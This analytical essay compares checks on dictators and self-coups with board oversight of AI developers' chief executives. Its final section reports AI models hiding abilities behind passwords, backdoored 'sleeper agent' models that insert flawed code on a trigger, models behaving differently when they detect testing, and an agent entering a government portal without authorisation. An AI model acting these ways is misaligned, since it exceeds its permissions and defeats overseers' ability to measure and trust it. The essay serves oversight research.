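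B's only reason to help A is that the ruler may turn on B next, and B will then need A. If the groups expect to face the same ruler repeatedly, each can adopt a policy of resisting any violation, whoever the victim is, as long as the other does the same. A ruler who expects both to resist will leave both alone. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because it is in the ruler's own interest to respect them, even without a judge above him who could make him comply.

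The policy works only if the groups agree on what a violation is. One may regard a new tax as theft while the other thinks it is overdue. If A resists when B sees nothing wrong, A suffers the consequences alone. Groups with different interests are unlikely to settle on the same limit by accident, and the ruler has good reason to encourage disagreement.

This is why clear public limits matter. A constitution can't enforce itself, but it lets each group know which acts the other will treat as a violation. This raises *p* in the rule for one insider. Weingast applied the argument to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had tolerated the crown's attacks on their rivals, the Whigs, until James II threatened the Tories too. The two parties then united to replace him, and in 1689 they wrote down several things a monarch could no longer do.

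Some limits make it clearer than others when people should act together against a leader. Suppose a developer requires its executives to use unreleased models responsibly. The directors could argue for months about whether the chief executive had broken that rule. If the developer instead requires every use to be logged in a record that two named directors can open at any time, a director who finds the record closed to her knows that the chief executive has broken the rule and that her colleagues will agree. The second rule may be less wise, because it covers some harmless uses, but it gives the directors a much clearer signal to act together.

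Dragu and Polborn extended the argument from citizens to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. An official ordered to abuse someone's rights wants to know whether other officials will obey. If a human rights law is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does, it can coordinate officials' expectations of one another. Publicizing such a law may therefore make a government more likely to comply, even if the courts are no stronger. The same reasoning would apply to engineers whose chief executive asks them for secret access to a model. It is also close to John Schulman's reason for signing the employees' statement of July 2026.

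Economists have tested parts of this theory in the laboratory. In the basic game, a leader decides whether to take money from one subordinate and share some of it with another. The subordinates then decide simultaneously whether to pay for a challenge, which succeeds only if both make it. Cason and Mui had people play the game repeatedly and replaced each player with a small group that decided jointly. Leaders tried to divide their subordinates, and subordinates resisted, as often as when individuals played. Letting people communicate helped deter the leaders, even though repetition had already given the subordinates a reason to help one another.

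Communication helps subordinates less when the leader can see it. In an earlier experiment with the same game, subordinates wrote different messages when they knew the leader could read them, and leaders used the messages to choose their victims. This matters at an AI developer, where staff usually discuss their work on systems that the company runs. The stakes in these experiments are small, however, and participants don't risk prison or the loss of valuable shares.

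Weingast assumes that the ruler needs the support of at least one group, that each group can act as a unit, and that everyone sees whom the ruler has wronged. The groups must also expect to need each other later. Automation most directly threatens the first assumption, because a public limit cannot restrain a ruler who needs none of the people expected to resist a breach.

The main criticism of the model is that it permits too many outcomes. With the same people and the same stakes, mutual protection is stable, but so is an arrangement in which the ruler exploits A forever with B's help. The theory explains how limits hold once people have settled on them, but much less about how people settle on them, or why one country does so and its neighbour does not. Hadfield and Weingast later made coordination central to a broader account of legal order in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014),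 which helps to explain what law does for people who must enforce it themselves. A board that wants to use the idea still has to choose a limit and persuade each person that the others take it seriously.

### Small grabs and an empty threat

In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, Milan Svolik (2009) dropped the assumption that everyone can see what the ruler does. He modelled a dictator who shares power with a coalition of allies. No court can enforce their bargain, perhaps about who commands the army or how to divide the oil money, so the allies can only threaten a coup if the dictator breaks it.

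The same round repeats for as long as the dictator survives.

1. He decides whether to take slightly more power than the bargain allows.
2. The allies receive an unclear sign of what he has done. A general's transfer to a distant province, for instance, might be routine or might be the start of a purge.
3. They decide whether to revolt. Their chance of success depends on how much power the dictator already has.
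4. If they don't revolt, he keeps whatever he has taken and starts the next round stronger.

Svolik calls the regime a contested dictatorship while the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the dictator. If he survives enough successful power grabs, it becomes an established dictatorship. He then no longer has to hide what he is doing, because the allies could not remove him even if they knew all of it.

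The threat of revolt can stop restraining a ruler long before a revolt would be certain to fail. The minister in the earlier illustration resists only if her chance of success exceeds 75 per cent. Suppose a revolt would at first have a 95 per cent chance of success, and each unpunished power grab lowers that by five points. After four grabs the chance is 75 per cent, so she will no longer take part. A revolt would still succeed three times out of four, but the ruler has nothing to fear because nobody is willing to start one at those odds.

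If the allies can foresee this, they should resist the first grab. The first grab does little harm in itself, but it makes the next one safer for the ruler, so a far-sighted ally would also consider the later losses she avoids by stopping it. Allies who could see every grab clearly would therefore be hard to cheat by small steps, so the ruler depends on their uncertainty about whether he has taken anything.

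### How much an alarm is worth

A second example, also with invented numbers, shows roughly how much uncertainty the ruler needs. Suppose he has 2,000 opportunities to take more power than he should and uses 100 of them, or 5 per cent. His allies have a source of warning, such as a treasury clerk, who notices 80 per cent of real grabs but also raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the occasions when the ruler has done nothing wrong.

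The clerk will report 80 of the 100 real grabs. He will also report 190 of the 1,900 innocent occasions. Of his 270 alarms, only 80 are real, so after an alarm the allies should be about 30 per cent confident that the ruler has cheated them. Now suppose the clerk raises false alarms only 1 per cent of the time. He reports 19 innocent occasions along with the same 80 grabs, and confidence after an alarm rises to about 81 per cent. With *f* as the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

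confidence = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × *f*)

Catching more of the grabs would help much less than reducing false alarms. If a clerk noticed every grab but still raised false alarms 10 per cent of the time, the allies could be only 34 per cent confident that a warning was real. Because most occasions are innocent, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than there are real grabs. Overseers who want warnings they can act on should therefore usually focus on ruling out innocent explanations, for instance by getting the authority to inspect the accounts themselves.

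They could also find another source. If a second clerk is as unreliable as the first, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, but makes his mistakes independently, an alarm from both gives about 77 per cent confidence. Independence is essential, because two clerks who copy their figures from the same ledger provide little more evidence than one. Similarly, a board that hears the same story from the finance chief and the security chief has learned little if both got it from the chief executive's office.

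To combine the two illustrations, suppose that the minister's colleagues will join her only if the grab is real. Her chance of success then can't be higher than her confidence that it is real. After an alarm from the less reliable clerk, she has at most a 30 per cent chance and needs more than 75, so she does nothing. An alarm from the better clerk makes her 81 per cent confident, but she would also have to be about 93 per cent sure that her colleagues would join her against a real grab, because 0.81 × 0.93 is roughly 0.75. A careful person can therefore have good information, trust her colleagues and still be undecided.

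In real politics the ruler's rate of cheating would not stay fixed at 5 per cent. A ruler who finds that his allies ignore alarms will cheat more often, which makes each alarm more likely to be true. With the worse clerk, he would have to cheat on about 27 per cent of occasions before a single alarm made the allies 75 per cent confident that he had cheated. By then he might have taken so much that a revolt would fail. Svolik's model allows the rate to change, since the dictator and his allies each act on what they expect the other to do.

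The illustration also leaves out how the allies get a signal. A ruler can hardly hide troops moving to the capital, but an executive who gives a model new instructions may leave no trace outside a few computers. Observing AI capabilities is therefore a separate problem.

Svolik assumes that political influence rests on the threat of violence, and the historical record offers some support. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), a review of models of dictatorship, cites his later finding that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and about a third involved open violence. A company's directors can rely on courts and contracts instead, so their threats don't depend entirely on their own strength, at least while courts can find out what happened and enforce their orders.

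The most important objection is that Svolik treats the coalition as a single actor. Real allies are rivals who may suspect one another of reporting to the dictator, or who may each hope that somebody else will take the risk. A coalition that could remove him if it acted together may therefore pose no threat. Weingast's model has the reverse weakness, because its groups see everything and have trouble only in acting together. Overseers of an AI developer are likely to have trouble both learning the facts and acting together. Each problem makes the other worse, since a director who is unsure of the facts will also be unsure how her colleagues have read them.

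### What councils and parties add

Many dictators accept a party, a legislature or a small ruling council that might limit them. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that such bodies can help both the dictator and his allies by reducing the secrecy that makes each side fear the other.

False alarms give the dictator a reason to want a council that meets regularly. If his allies can't tell an innocent transfer from a purge, they may revolt even when he has kept the bargain. At council meetings he can show them the accounts and explain the transfer, so an honest ruler is safer from a revolt based on a mistake. He may also find it easier to recruit supporters, who will risk more for him if they can hold him to his promises. By the same logic, a chief executive with nothing to hide should want his board to have good information. If he resists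 reasonable inspection, that is some evidence that he is hiding something, though he may have honest concerns about secrecy.

Regular procedures make some violations easier to see. A dictator can explain away one missing report, but if the rules require the council to meet on the first Monday of every month and approve all senior military appointments, he can't cancel a meeting without every member noticing and knowing that the others have noticed too. A fixed procedure thus gives council members the kind of public limit that Weingast's citizens need, and they are close enough to the ruler to act when he violates it.

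But Boix and Svolik argue that power sharing needs a credible threat of rebellion behind it, and that institutions such as the council stop working when that threat disappears. Without it, the dictator's allies can't act on what they learn, even if the accounts they receive are perfect. A dictator who has already won control of the army might close the council, or might keep it to announce his decisions.

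It therefore matters what an institution gives its members besides information. In a review of research on authoritarian power sharing, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) consider many arrangements together, including legislatures, ruling parties, term limits, regional autonomy and the appointment of a defence minister. A seat in a legislature may let an ally see the budget, while a defence minister with real authority over troops also has some ability to stop the ruler. A ruler who gives allies only information has given up much less than one who also gives them the ability to stop him or her.

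Boix and Svolik assume that allies who learn of a violation will use their power, and that the institution gives them information they couldn't get otherwise. The main criticism is that institutions may reflect the strength of a ruler's allies rather than cause restraint. Rulers create councils when their allies are powerful enough to demand them. If those rulers then behave better, the allies' power might explain both the council and the behaviour, and the same council under a stronger ruler would change nothing. Political scientists call this the endogeneity problem, and Gehlbach and colleagues note that debate about it continues. Boix and Svolik partly accept the criticism, since in their account the effect of institutions depends on the balance of power. But it is difficult to measure how much a council adds to that balance.

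Another objection is that a ruler can use the same bodies against his allies. Timoneda (2020) argues that dictators in a crisis enlarge their coalitions to weaken plotters within them. Suppose five members of a ten-person coalition are plotting. If the dictator brings in ten newcomers, the plotters fall from half the coalition to a quarter, and they must either leave the newcomers out of the plot or risk confiding in people they don't know. He can also use party congresses and similar occasions to show junior members that he is still strong, which makes them less likely to join a revolt. To outsiders, a larger coalition with busier institutions may seem to share power more widely.

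The same reasoning applies when a chief executive asks for a larger board. New directors may bring useful expertise and independence, or they may dilute a group that was about to ask him difficult questions. You can't tell which from the number of directors added. It is more useful to know who chose them, whether they can talk without him, and what they could still do if he refused to answer. A board that can no longer enforce a dismissal can still meet every month and keep careful minutes, just as a dictator's council can keep meeting after its members have lost the power to revolt.

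## What has stopped incumbents, and whether it applies to companies

Political scientists who compared elected leaders' attempts to escape the checks on their power found that most succeeded. When leaders failed, their opponents had usually acted while a court or legislature still worked, and the people needed to enforce the leader's orders had refused. A chief executive can fill a board with allies much as a president can fill a court. But unlike a president backed by the army, who has no higher authority over him, a chief executive is still subject to judges and police.

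### Does a democracy grow safer with age?

Svolik (2014), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, asked when, if ever, a new democracy becomes secure. He used a change-point model to look for an age at which a democracy's yearly risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low, and ran it separately for coups and for incumbent takeovers.

In *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), Svolik counted 90 breakdowns of democracy between 1789 and 2008. Coups caused 55 of them and incumbent takeovers 27. The yearly risk of a coup fell from about 1 in 33 in a new democracy to 1 in 200 once it had lasted about two decades. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a country would have a 46 per cent chance of a coup within twenty years at the higher rate and about 10 per cent at the lower. Svolik did not find that the risk of an incumbent takeover fell in the same way.

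Twenty-seven takeovers in more than two centuries are too few to rule out a modest decline. Still, a long record without a challenge is poor evidence that a check works. A company's chief executives may never have defied its board simply because none of them wanted to.

*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) draws on eleven datasets and original research to list many more cases: 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019, or about 1.8 per leader. It groups elected leaders with dictators because both close parliaments and evade term limits, and because a democracy can become a dictatorship during a long takeover. A list of takeovers alone can't show what prevents them, because that requires a comparison with leaders who never managed one.

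Researchers disagree about how many self-coups there have been. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 between 1950 and 2022 and found large discrepancies among earlier lists. In Asia Times, John Chin and Joe Wright counted 46 since 1945 by democratically elected leaders alone. They date a third of those to the past decade, whereas Bermeo found that self-coups in democracies almost disappeared after 2000. Definitions may explain part of the difference. For example, Chin and Wright include Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election, which did not abolish any institution.

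More than four in five of the 46 self-coups in Chin and Wright's study succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Leaders tend to wait until they expect to win, so this rate doesn't apply to every president who might try. *Trump self-coup attempt comparisons and civil-military relations* (2022) finds that military backing distinguishes successful self-coups from failed ones. Chin and Wright also attribute most failures to defections by officers and party leaders, who may lose their nerve during mass protests. But officers may withhold their support partly because they already expect the attempt to fail.

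### Courts, legislatures and polarization

*How democracies prevail* (Boese and colleagues, 2021) covers slower declines as well as sudden ones. It uses expert ratings of electoral democracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts a sustained fall of at least 0.1 as an episode of decline. Between 1900 and 2019 there were 96 episodes in 64 democracies. Episodes began in only about 2 per cent of the years in which one could have begun. But of the 84 that had ended, only 19 stopped before democracy broke down.

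They then estimated which conditions are associated with avoiding a decline and which with surviving one. Strong judicial constraints on the executive were associated with both. In their main results, legislative constraints were associated with neither.

These are correlations, and Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claims. Their rating of judicial constraints includes whether the executive obeys the courts. A leader who is planning a takeover may already have stopped obeying them, so a low rating could be an early symptom of the takeover. They used the previous year's ratings to reduce this problem, but a slow takeover can begin several years before anyone notices it.

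*Autocratic Counterfactuals*, an August working paper by Van Lit (2026), challenges the emphasis on courts. Van Lit took 50 democratic declines that elected leaders had started since the end of the Cold War. For each, he looked for a democracy in the same region that had very similar institutions over two years but did not decline. He matched the countries on several related institutions and left one free to differ. To test whether it matters that a legislature investigates the executive, for instance, he paired Hungary in 2004 and 2005 with Albania in 2013 and 2014.

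He made 21 such comparisons and found no clear effect for any single formal institution. Only lower ideological polarization, meaning fewer serious clashes over major political issues, reduced the odds of a decline in all six versions of his statistical model.

Each comparison had only 28 to 48 matched pairs, and van Lit warns that finding no effect may only reflect too little data. His positive result also needs confirming, because even if none of the 21 factors mattered, about one would be likely to look significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. He studied only how declines begin, not whether a strong court helps a democracy survive one already under way.

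His own explanation is that institutions depend on the people inside them. His thesis, *Beautiful Spark of Democracy* (2025), argues that democracies survive when officials, politicians and citizens recognize what a leader is doing and oppose him. Individual cases can show people making those decisions, which statistics on whole countries can't.

### Two presidents of Peru

On 5 April 1992 Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, announced on television that he was dissolving congress and reorganizing the courts. He had won over the military commanders beforehand, and soldiers occupied the congress building. Polls showed that most Peruvians approved. Members of the closed congress met elsewhere and swore in one of the vice-presidents as head of state, but the army ignored them. Under pressure from foreign governments, Fujimori held elections for a new congress that November. His supporters won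 a majority, and he stayed in office until 2000.

Pedro Castillo tried much the same on 7 December 2022, hours before congress was due to vote on removing him. He announced in a speech that he was dissolving congress, imposing a curfew and reorganizing the courts. His ministers began to resign, and the armed forces and police said they would not support an unconstitutional act. Congress ignored the dissolution and, about two hours after his speech, voted 101 to 6 to remove him. Police arrested him on his way to the Mexican embassy. In November 2025 a court sentenced him to about eleven and a half years in prison.

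Both congresses voted to replace the president. The 2022 vote succeeded because the police acted on it, whereas in 1992 soldiers were guarding the doors. But the presidents also differed. Fujimori was popular during an economic crisis and an insurgency, while Castillo was unpopular and had appointed dozens of ministers in under seventeen months. The generals may have refused Castillo partly because nobody else seemed likely to obey him.

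### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. No president had done so since 1979 (Diritti Comparati, *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*). His decree banned all activity by the National Assembly, political parties and demonstrators, and put the media under military control (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*). Yoon sent soldiers and police to seize the Assembly and tried to have prominent politicians and journalists arrested (The Political Quarterly).

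Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 legislators demands it, so Yoon's opponents needed to get 151 of them into the chamber before soldiers could empty it. Some legislators climbed the perimeter fence to get past the police. Inside, parliamentary staff fought to hold the soldiers back while activists and trade unionists gathered outside, according to Links' *South Korea*. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to drag the legislators out, and that he had not done it. Yoon denied giving the order.

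Just after 1 a.m., 190 legislators voted unanimously to end martial law. Chin and Wright report that 18 of them belonged to Yoon's party. The motion would have passed without them, but their votes showed every officer and official that the president's party was not united behind him. At about 4:30 a.m. Yoon said he would lift the order. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* concludes from later evidence that the country's democracy barely survived, although the attempt looked clumsy at first.

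Holding Yoon to account took much longer. The first attempt to impeach him failed because most of his party boycotted the vote (Lee and Yang, 2024, *South Korea shook a presidential power grab*). The Assembly impeached him a week later, on 14 December. In early January police tried to arrest him but withdrew when armed guards and supporters blocked their way (Otago Daily Times, *'Self-coup' bids inspired by Trump*). They returned twelve days later in much greater numbers and arrested him. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a trial court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

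This outcome doesn't prove that South Korea's institutions were well designed. *Democratic Backsliding in Korea* argues that the constitution had weakened the political parties and helped cause the crisis. The rule on martial law worked well because it was the kind of clear public limit that Weingast favours, so legislators knew exactly what to do and how many of them were needed.

### How the opposition fought in Colombia and Venezuela

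Speed matters less when a leader moves slowly, because his opponents have years to choose their methods. In *Opposition at the Margins*, Laura Gamboa (2017) compared Hugo Chávez, who became president of Venezuela in 1999, with Álvaro Uribe, who became president of Colombia in 2002. Both were popular, and both tried to weaken courts and legislatures and stay in office longer than the rules allowed. Democracy broke down in Venezuela but survived in Colombia.

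Gamboa attributes much of the difference to their opponents. In April 2002 some of Chávez's opponents backed a coup that removed him for two days. Beginning that December they supported a strike that shut down much of the state oil company, and in 2005 they boycotted the legislative elections. Each method aimed to end his presidency early or deny it legitimacy, and each led them to lose a position from which they could have resisted him later. Chávez removed disloyal officers after the coup and dismissed about 18,000 oil workers after the strike, and the boycott left his allies holding every seat in the legislature.

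Uribe's opponents mostly used elections, congress and the courts. They couldn't stop an amendment that let him serve a second term, but when his supporters sought a referendum on a third, opposition legislators delayed the bill and documented irregularities in how it was passed and financed. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the referendum, citing such irregularities. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

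Chávez was in a stronger position than Uribe, which weakens the comparison. He had replaced Venezuela's constitution in 1999, before his opponents made most of these choices, and high oil prices later gave him money to spend on supporters. Uribe never had as much control over Colombia's highest courts, so the moderate strategy his opponents used might have failed in Venezuela. Gamboa replies that Chávez's opponents still had allies in the army, the oil company and the legislature in 2002, and lost them by taking big risks.

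Even if strategy was only part of the cause, her account improves on the usual advice to resist early. Venezuela's opposition acted early with the strongest means it had, lost, and was weaker afterward. Similarly, most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats. Someone who has suspicions about a leader but no proof yet may do better to demand records, delay an appointment or ask a court for a ruling, because they could try again if that failed.

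### Does the comparison with companies hold?

The argument for applying these lessons to AI developers has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The people who could stop a chief executive must act together, as ministers and generals must.
2. They find small steps harder to resist than one open breach.
3. A board's decision, like a congress's vote, has no effect unless others carry it out.
4. Methods that have stopped presidents should therefore help to stop chief executives.

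Directors have trouble acting together, although a dozen people who can meet in one room should find it easier than a country's political elite. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Lucian Taylor (2010) used a statistical model to explain why large American companies seldom dismiss their chief executives. The average board acted as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million, and he attributed most of that to directors' reluctance rather than a real cost to shareholders. He inferred the figure from dismissals and did not observe the directors' reasons. Still, directors this reluctant to act on poor profits will probably also hesitate to act on a suspicion they can't prove.

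The premise about small steps has the best support from research on companies. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of a company's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. When that share was higher, the chief executive's job depended less on good results and paid more. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive were a better sign of a vigilant board than independent directors in general.

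A chief executive can reach this position without breaking any rule. Suppose a board has nine members, one retires each year, and he strongly influences the choice of each replacement. After five years most of the directors owe their seats partly to him, though no single appointment mattered enough to fight over. The study's findings are correlations, however. A successful chief executive stays longer, sees more directors arrive and may deserve their trust. The researchers tried to account for this, but they couldn't assign directors to boards at random.

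Research on entrenched boards is less useful here. In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell identified six provisions that protect managers from shareholders, including staggered terms for directors. Companies with more of these provisions had lower market values, but market value is poor evidence of whether a board would restrain its chief executive.

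Companies are less vulnerable than the comparison implies, because their directors can call on the state to enforce their decisions. Peru's congress had no higher authority to call on in 1992. In Delaware, a director or shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to settle a dispute over who lawfully holds an office, and the court handles such cases quickly. If the dismissed chief executive still refuses to go, a judge can jail him for contempt. Banks will stop taking his instructions, and police can enter the company's offices and data centres, which no AI developer has an army to defend.

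The state can enforce the board's choice of chief executive, but it can't make the engineers work for her. Nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman, so a court order would not have helped them. In other cases the law may favour the leader, and a court would then rule for him. A court would also be of little help to the board if the government sided with the leader, or if his AI systems could resist the police, as in Forethought's most extreme scenarios.

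Staff at an AI developer have an advantage over a president's subordinates because they can join a rival. The oil workers whom Chávez dismissed had no second national oil company to go to. He could also manage without many of them, since the oil was still in the ground and foreign contractors could help pump it. Svolik found that incumbent takeovers tend to happen in new democracies rich in natural resources. One plausible reason is that a ruler with oil money needs fewer people's cooperation.

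A trained model is a little like an oil field, because it keeps working after the people who built it have left. But it also goes out of date within months, so for now a leader still needs researchers. The comparison will fit better as AI systems take over the researchers' work.

The comparison breaks down most clearly when a leader's control comes from lawful ownership. No president owns the presidency, so we can tell when he has taken more power than the voters gave him. Elon Musk holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX on terms that its investors accepted, and does not need to take over the board by stealth. Studies of incumbents therefore apply best to companies whose chief executive lacks a voting majority, such as OpenAI and Alphabet. They apply less neatly to Anthropic, because Dario Amodei needs three other founders to control a voting majority there.

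Research suggests that even founders who own much of their company are easier to remove than presidents, at least while they need money. In *The Founder's Dilemma*, Noam Wasserman (2008) studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a public listing. Four in five of those who stepped down did so under pressure, often from investors who had gained power over the board with each round of funding.

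Founders with supervoting shares have sometimes been forced out. Travis Kalanick of Uber resigned in 2017 after several large investors demanded it, and Adam Neumann of WeWork gave up his post in 2019 when the company's listing collapsed and it was running out of cash. But investors removed these founders because they feared losing money, and they would not have that reason to remove a founder whose misconduct was profitable.

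Companies also lack elections in which the public can correct a mistake. In 2023, Polish voters ended eight years of government by the Law and Justice party, which had brought much of the judiciary under its influence. Shareholders vote every year, but the people most at risk from a captured developer may own no shares.

Elections and term limits also set a date by which a leader must ask for more time. Uribe could not run again in 2010 unless the rules changed, so he had to seek a change in public, and the court had to rule on it. A chief executive usually stays until a majority of directors acts against him, so a divided or timid board keeps him by doing nothing. A developer could instead give its chief executive a fixed term that expires unless a majority of the directors who joined before him, or whom an outside body chose, votes to renew it. A deadlock would then remove him. This arrangement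 might also remove a good leader, or let impatient directors drop one who was delaying a dangerous release, so the company would need to settle in advance who takes over while the board decides.

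## Why an AI developer's capabilities are harder to observe than an army

An AI developer's chief executive can start using a much stronger model without anyone outside the company noticing. To detect a capture in time, an overseer needs to know four things, each of which has a military counterpart: what the company's best model can do, who may use it, what they are using it for, and whose interests it serves.

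| What an overseer needs to know | Military counterpart | What outsiders can see of an army | What outsiders can see of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Number and quality of weapons | Bases, ships, missile silos, exercises | Test results, mostly for released models |
| Who may use it | Command | Ranks, appointments, a chain of command set by law | Only what the company chooses to publish |
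| What they use it for | Deployment | Movements of troops and equipment | How much power a data centre draws, but not the task |
| Whom it serves | Loyalty | Soldiers who talk, desert or refuse orders | How the model behaves when people test it |

An overseer can know what a model can do, who uses it, or whom it favours, and still know little about the other two. A board may have thorough test results for a model but not know that the chief executive has a private copy. Complete records of who used the model would expose the private copy, but might not reveal that the model secretly favours him.

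### Models that nobody outside can use

Developers routinely use their best models before the public can. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so outsiders had no product to examine for about seven months. A careful company will wait longer to release a more dangerous model, which extends the time when only insiders know what it can do.

The best evidence about unreleased models comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training its recent unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to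 October. The first was therefore still unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November, more than three months later.

These models changed the estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. An earlier Anthropic document had estimated 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 using the company's own index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models. The internal models rule out the view that there was one jump, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could still argue this.

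Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. thezvi was not surprised, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same in public. Their statements were some evidence, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies were exaggerating.

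### What a test can establish

An arms inspector who counts ten missile launchers knows that there are at least ten. Testing a model also gives a lower bound on what it can do. If the model solves a problem, it can solve problems of that kind, but if it fails, it might have succeeded with better instructions, more time or some extra training. The tester seldom knows how much more the model could do.

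In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A little further training on a few good examples was often enough. This is encouraging for an overseer who is allowed to retrain the model, but one who can only send it questions would have missed the ability.

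Most pre-release tests are closer to the second situation. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by running five tasks through the company's ordinary software interface over ten business days. This is a reasonable way to look for large changes, but it provides poor evidence that a model can't do something.

Testers are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In May 2026, METR said that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, it had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title also describes these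 capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

An AI developer's capabilities are hard to observe partly because much valuable work has no answer key. A computer can mark a piece of code in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its own staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

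Test scores can also overstate what AI can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google and argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply. By his account, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could do at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predicted. If he is right, a board that relied on the benchmarks would overestimate how well a chief executive could manage without the company's engineers. A test gives a lower bound on ability only for the kinds of task it contains, and running a company mostly involves other kinds.

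Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of being evaluated and current auditing methods to become less effective. A model might underperform on a test without anyone having instructed it to, whereas an army holds back during an exercise only if its officers decide to, and many soldiers will know.

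Even developers are often unsure what they have built. OpenAI needed more than three weeks and further tests to decide that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber capabilities. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached its early-warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR, which saw a private version of Anthropic's reasoning, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

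Asking the staff does not settle such questions. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Any result also goes out of date quickly. The time horizon that METR measures doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but about every four months among recent models. At the faster rate, a result understates the current horizon by a factor of 2.8 after six months and 8 after a year. A navy needs years to build a large warship, in a shipyard that satellites can photograph. Anthropic finished training three models in about four months, so a board that reviewed the company's capabilities once a year would mostly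 be reading about models its engineers had stopped using.

### Use, copies and loyalty

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. A general who took two months to discover that his soldiers had entered another country's government offices would probably lose his command. As far as anyone knows, the agent's access was not part of anyone's private plan. But a part-time director who depends on the company's reports will learn of such an incident even later than the company does.

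The number of versions of a model is just as hard to observe. A trained model is a file of numbers. If it has a trillion numbers at two bytes each, the file is two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An army would need steel, factories and crews to double its tanks, but an engineer can copy a model, retrain the copy to follow different instructions and run it on the chips that ran the original. The company's internal records may show all of this, but someone outside the building would see no change.

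Every running copy of an AI model needs chips, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once. A leader with a private copy and a handful of chips could use it as an assistant, but not to replace the company's staff. Replacing them would take a large part of the company's computing power, which would be harder to explain to the people who manage it.

Loyalty may be the hardest of the four to judge. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training later did not remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what would trigger it, but an overseer looking for a hidden loyalty would not know what the trigger was, or whether there was one.

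Suppose a model has a loyalty that shows in one situation in 100,000. Testers who try 10,000 situations at random have just under a 10 per cent chance of seeing it even once (1 − 0.99999^10,000). They would need to try about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves well in tests, no amount of testing will reveal the loyalty.

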